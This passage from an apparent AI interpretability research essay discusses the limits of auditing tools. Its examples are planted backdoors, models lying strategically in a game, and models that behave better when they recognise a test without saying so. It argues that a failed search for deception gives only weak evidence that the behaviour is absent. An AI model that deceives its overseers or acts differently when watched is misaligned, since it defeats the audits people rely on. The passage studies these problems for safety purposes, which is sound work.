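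SafeSeek is also a favorable case because the researchers added the backdoors by fine-tuning and knew what to remove. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) studied models of three sizes with backdoors that developers had planted during pretraining to make them switch languages. Some of the attention heads that responded to the trigger also represented the output language in normal use, so ablating them could harm the models' ordinary French or German output.

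A close match to a known feature, the equivalent of a good AUROC, is a less reliable sign of what removing the feature will do. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) compared how closely SAE features matched known features with how specific the effects of ablating them were. The correlation was 0.86 across 21 features in a good SAE and 0.47 across 18 in a bad one. Both correlations exclude features that never activated. Two of these, in the good SAE, had a cosine similarity of over 0.999 to a known feature but did not activate on any of the 500 samples that contained it.

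A small trial of the intervention may be the best predictor of its success. *Predictive Memory Localization* (2026) tried to forecast whether an intervention would change a targeted piece of a model's knowledge without damaging related knowledge. Knowing where the model seemed to store the information added little. The response to a weak version of the intervention was much more informative, and forecasts for new items reached an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.83 in three models. Someone who can try the intervention on a small scale may not need a separate score to predict the result.

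### Claiming that a behavior is absent

An explanation needs to be most complete when it is used to claim that a model does nothing unsafe, because any part it leaves out could be the dangerous one. A researcher who finds no deceptive step in a circuit has learned little if the rest of the model can produce the answer without it.

But the existing completeness scores can't support such a claim. If the model doesn't show the behavior on any test prompt, m(full) is about the same as m(∅), so the score's denominator is close to zero and the result is meaningless. Even a perfect score on one set of prompts gives no information about a trigger that nobody has tried.

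A failed search is also weak evidence if the tool often misses what researchers are looking for. In *The Secret Agenda* (2025), 38 models lied strategically in a game, but SAE features that automatic labeling had linked to deception failed tests of both activation and steering. In a separate insider-trading scenario, unlabeled activations taken together did carry a useful signal, so activations can contain useful information even where the labeled features are unreliable. Barez and colleagues add that finding no "deception circuit" in a proxy model, which researchers study in place of the real one, doesn't show that the real model has none.

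The rate of missed problems on models known to have the behavior is a more practical measure. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden problem, and uses a tool that finds 58% of such problems, the best success rate in AuditBench. If the tool never raises false alarms and finds nothing, the chance of a problem falls only to about 4.5%:

(0.10 × 0.42) / (0.10 × 0.42 + 0.90) ≈ 0.045

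Even this assumes the tool would do as well on the real problem as on the planted ones. Activation oracles did far worse when a quirk came from the original preference data, so the true miss rate could be much higher. A developer can use the calculation to say how much a failed search should reduce concern, but not to claim that the behavior is absent.

### When there is no reference

Sometimes researchers have neither a known circuit nor a confirmed behavior. For example, a model may behave better because it recognizes that it is being tested, without mentioning the test. Developers discuss this concern in system cards, the reports they publish with new models. Researchers can see the good behavior but can't look up the reason for it, so they can't compute an AUROC against the true explanation.

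Researchers can still test the proposed explanation's predictions. If a model behaves well because it has recognized a test, removing signs of a test from the prompt should make it behave worse. Karvonen and colleagues use this approach in CHIVE, where no tool improved an agent's predictions. The approach also depends on finding the right edit. A realistic prompt may differ from an obvious test in other ways that affect the answer, and the model may respond to a sign that the researchers haven't noticed.

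Another option is to suppress the internal signal that seems to represent being tested. If the model then behaves worse, the signal may have been responsible for its better behavior, or the suppression may have damaged the model more generally. Suppressing random signals of the same strength and checking performance on unrelated tasks would help distinguish these explanations. If the model's behavior doesn't change, it may still represent the test in another way, much as a backup component can hide the effect of ablating another.

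Researchers could also train a model organism to behave differently when it recognizes a test, so that they know the correct answer when they grade a tool. But the tool might succeed by finding traces of that training, so its success rate would be most informative for models that acquired the behavior in a similar way.
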